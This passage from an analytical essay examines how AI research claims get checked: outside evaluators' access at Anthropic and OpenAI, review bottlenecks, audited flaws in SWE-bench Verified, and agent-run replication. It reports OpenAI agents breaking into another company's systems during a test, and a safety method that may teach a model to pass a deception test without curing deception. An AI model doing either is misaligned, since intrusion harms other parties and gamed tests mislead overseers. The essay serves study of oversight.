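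Only the arrangement at Anthropic gives evaluators nearly the access of an employee. thezvi points out that OpenAI's evaluators cannot read the company's Slack, and that none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators will receive source code, training data and intermediate versions of models where their work requires them.

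According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express based on unnamed sources, the two companies were also demanding strict editorial control as late as 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei had called for publication "without editorial control". Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks. It keeps the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

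Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another difficulty. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR has less of this problem because it relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although it accepts free use of the companies' models.

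The METR team might notice a false research result at Anthropic. Staff may tell the team whatever they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, so it can hear about failed experiments and private doubts, the kind of knowledge that Peterson and Panofsky found scientists share by word of mouth. But METR's task is to judge risks, incidents and practices. That would include a faulty result that led Anthropic to think a dangerous model was safe, but probably not a claim that some training method reduces flattery by four points, and six people couldn't examine many such claims anyway. Transluce comes closest to checking research itself, since flawed alignment tests can produce false results in every study that uses them.

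### More claims than checkers

Dozens of laboratories tested a single claim about LK-99. In AI-run research, claims can easily outnumber the experienced readers available to check them, because agents increase the number of results much faster than anyone can add such readers.

Anthropic has already met this problem with code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint inside the company, and that Anthropic describes this as an example of Amdahl's law. The law gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

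overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left unchanged + share made faster ÷ gain in that part)

Suppose review takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project then goes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6 times as fast, and review takes up 71% of the remaining time. Even if everything else took no time, the project would go only five times as fast. To go faster than that, a manager would have to shorten the review or give it to AI as well.

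Public output is growing too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, makes about 2.6 million public commits (saved changes to code) a week on the code-hosting site GitHub. NeurIPS received about 21,600 papers in 2025, up from about 15,700 the year before. It still found reviewers by recruiting them in similar numbers, largely from among the authors, but reviewers rarely rerun anything in the few hours they spend on a paper. Mathematicians face a similar backlog with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

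In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Three outside researchers investigated it, with a total of six days on site. They had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The incident was among the most prominent AI incidents of the year, and an ordinary result would have had fewer investigators.

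Organic correction, in which people test a result by trying to use it, gives some reason to be less pessimistic about the numbers. Companies have a strong incentive to test results this way. If a new training method doesn't work, a company's next model will be worse than expected and it will have wasted expensive computing time, so false claims about capability tend to get caught without formal replication.

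Safety results get less of this protection. Suppose a company adopts a method meant to stop a model from deceiving its users, but the method only teaches the model to pass the test for deception. The scores are good, so unless someone investigates further, the failure stays hidden until someone notices the model deceiving people. By then, the method may have been used in several models.

### Results that alarm nobody

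Physicists could tell from relativity that OPERA's result was probably wrong before anyone had inspected a cable. Someone who reads that a new training method cuts deceptive answers from 20% to 15% has no comparable reason for doubt, because no established theory predicts what the method should achieve. A gain of five points seems reasonable, but so would a gain of two or ten points, or no gain at all.

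The odds rule from the discussion of prior probability can illustrate the difference with invented numbers. Suppose a study always reports a gain when the method works, and one study in five reports a gain when it doesn't, because of a fault in the test or the analysis. A reported gain is then five times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't.

| Claim (illustrative) | Odds before | Odds after the study | Likely reaction |
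|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos beat light | 1,000,000 to 1 against | 200,000 to 1 against | Look for the fault |
| A training method helps a little | Even | 5 to 1 in favour | Accept it and move on |

The two studies are equally unreliable. In the second case the reader sensibly raises their belief to 83% on the evidence, but one in six such claims is false, and nobody has a particular reason to look for the false ones. If a later method builds on five such claims, and their faults are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 40% (0.83⁵).

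Physicists could also test OPERA's claim by its consequences, such as the electron–positron pairs that ICARUS looked for and did not find. A modest gain from a training method implies little else that could be tested. If the gain does not appear in another model, the inventors can say that the other model is different, and they may well be right.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is the best-measured quantity in AI, yet Pachocki writes in OpenAI's post that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which level of it. Text-prediction scores do tend to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power. Outsiders therefore have some idea of what a graph of these scores should look like, which may be one reason they examine its shape so closely. There is no similar regularity for honesty or willingness to accept correction.

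Alignment researchers do have some prior doubt. Most would be sceptical of a claim to have made a model impossible to manipulate, because people have repeatedly broken earlier defences. As with LK-99, the doubt comes from a record of failed claims. It protects the field against extravagant claims, but the ten improvements that Chen and colleagues' agents reported, or a hundred smaller ones, would not prompt it.

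### A coding test that failed correct answers

SWE-bench Verified shows how long an error can last when it alarms no one, even in a benchmark used across the industry. Each task gives a model a real software project and a description of a fault in it. The model writes a repair, and automatic tests check whether it works. The score is the percentage of tasks for which the repair passes.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because it knew the original SWE-bench had bad tests. It hired 93 programmers to screen 1,699 tasks, removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests, and kept 500. AI companies then quoted the scores when they launched models. A rise from 70% to 73% was consistent with what people knew about AI, and people expected scores to improve.

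By early 2026 the best scores on the benchmark had risen slowly to about 80%, and the slowdown led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. It selected the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the total, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each one. On 23 February 2026, eighteen months after the benchmark's release, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flawed tests or descriptions.

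That comes to 82 tasks. In 49 of them, the tests required details of the original programmer's fix, for example by calling a new function by a name that wasn't in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description. In both cases, a model could do the task as described and still fail. The remaining seven had other faults.

The 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model kept failing, and tests that reject correct answers cause such failures. The 82 known cases make up 16.4% of the whole set. An audit of hard tasks also misses tests that are too lenient, because models can pass them with bad repairs, which makes the tasks look easy.

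Even 16.4% is a large error compared with the differences people used the test to measure. A three-point lead is 15 tasks, and more than five times that many were flawed. If no model could pass a flawed task honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the leading models were already close to that. A model could still pass a flawed task by remembering the original repair, including the function name, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A higher score near the top could therefore reflect better recall of the repairs rather than better programming.

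Rerunning the benchmark would have reproduced the error every time, because the faulty tests were part of the benchmark. Others had criticised SWE-bench's tests earlier, but finding the extent of the problem took several hundred careful readings of dull code. The company that did them had created the benchmark and had a practical reason to care. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, released in September 2025. An audit of SWE-bench Pro followed in July 2026.

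### Checking claims that no person would bother with

AI agents might be the best remedy for this kind of neglect. People test famous claims because it is interesting and good for their careers. Agents don't need those incentives. They could rerun the code from thousands of unremarkable papers, vary the settings and look for results that depend on a single faulty test. They could also do jobs like reading 138 programming tasks every month.

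The cost would be small. Rerunning the code for all 21,600 NeurIPS submissions would cost about $35,000 in model use at $1.60 a paper, the higher of the two CORE-Bench figures. Many papers would need more work, and some would need expensive chips, but even at a hundred times the cost, the total would be $3.5 million. In psychology, where about one published article in 500 is a direct replication, checking only the analyses of every paper with public data would be a major change.

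Agents could help even if their judgement stayed mediocre. Suppose again that 5% of papers have a serious flaw, and that the checker from the earlier example catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 10% of sound papers. Among 21,600 papers, it would give about 2,800 warnings, some 2,050 of them false. If an expert needed a day to look into each warning, checking them all would take about 13 working years, compared with 98 for spending a day on every paper. The experts would do about an eighth of the work and still find most of the serious errors.

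This case is strong and probably holds for published research that comes with its code and data. For research inside companies, someone would first have to give the agents access. Evaluators with the access METR has at Anthropic could run the agents there, though the company could still redact the findings. If the company ran the agents itself, it would decide which failures to report.

The checkers would also have to make different mistakes from the systems that did the research, which is hard to arrange when models share so many errors. Organisers could measure this by planting known faults in the papers, including some in the tests themselves, and counting how many each checker missed. They would need to publish every outcome, because a register of only the exciting failures would mislead readers in the way Nissen and colleagues describe. They would still have to pay for the 13 person-years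 of expert time needed each year to investigate little-known claims.
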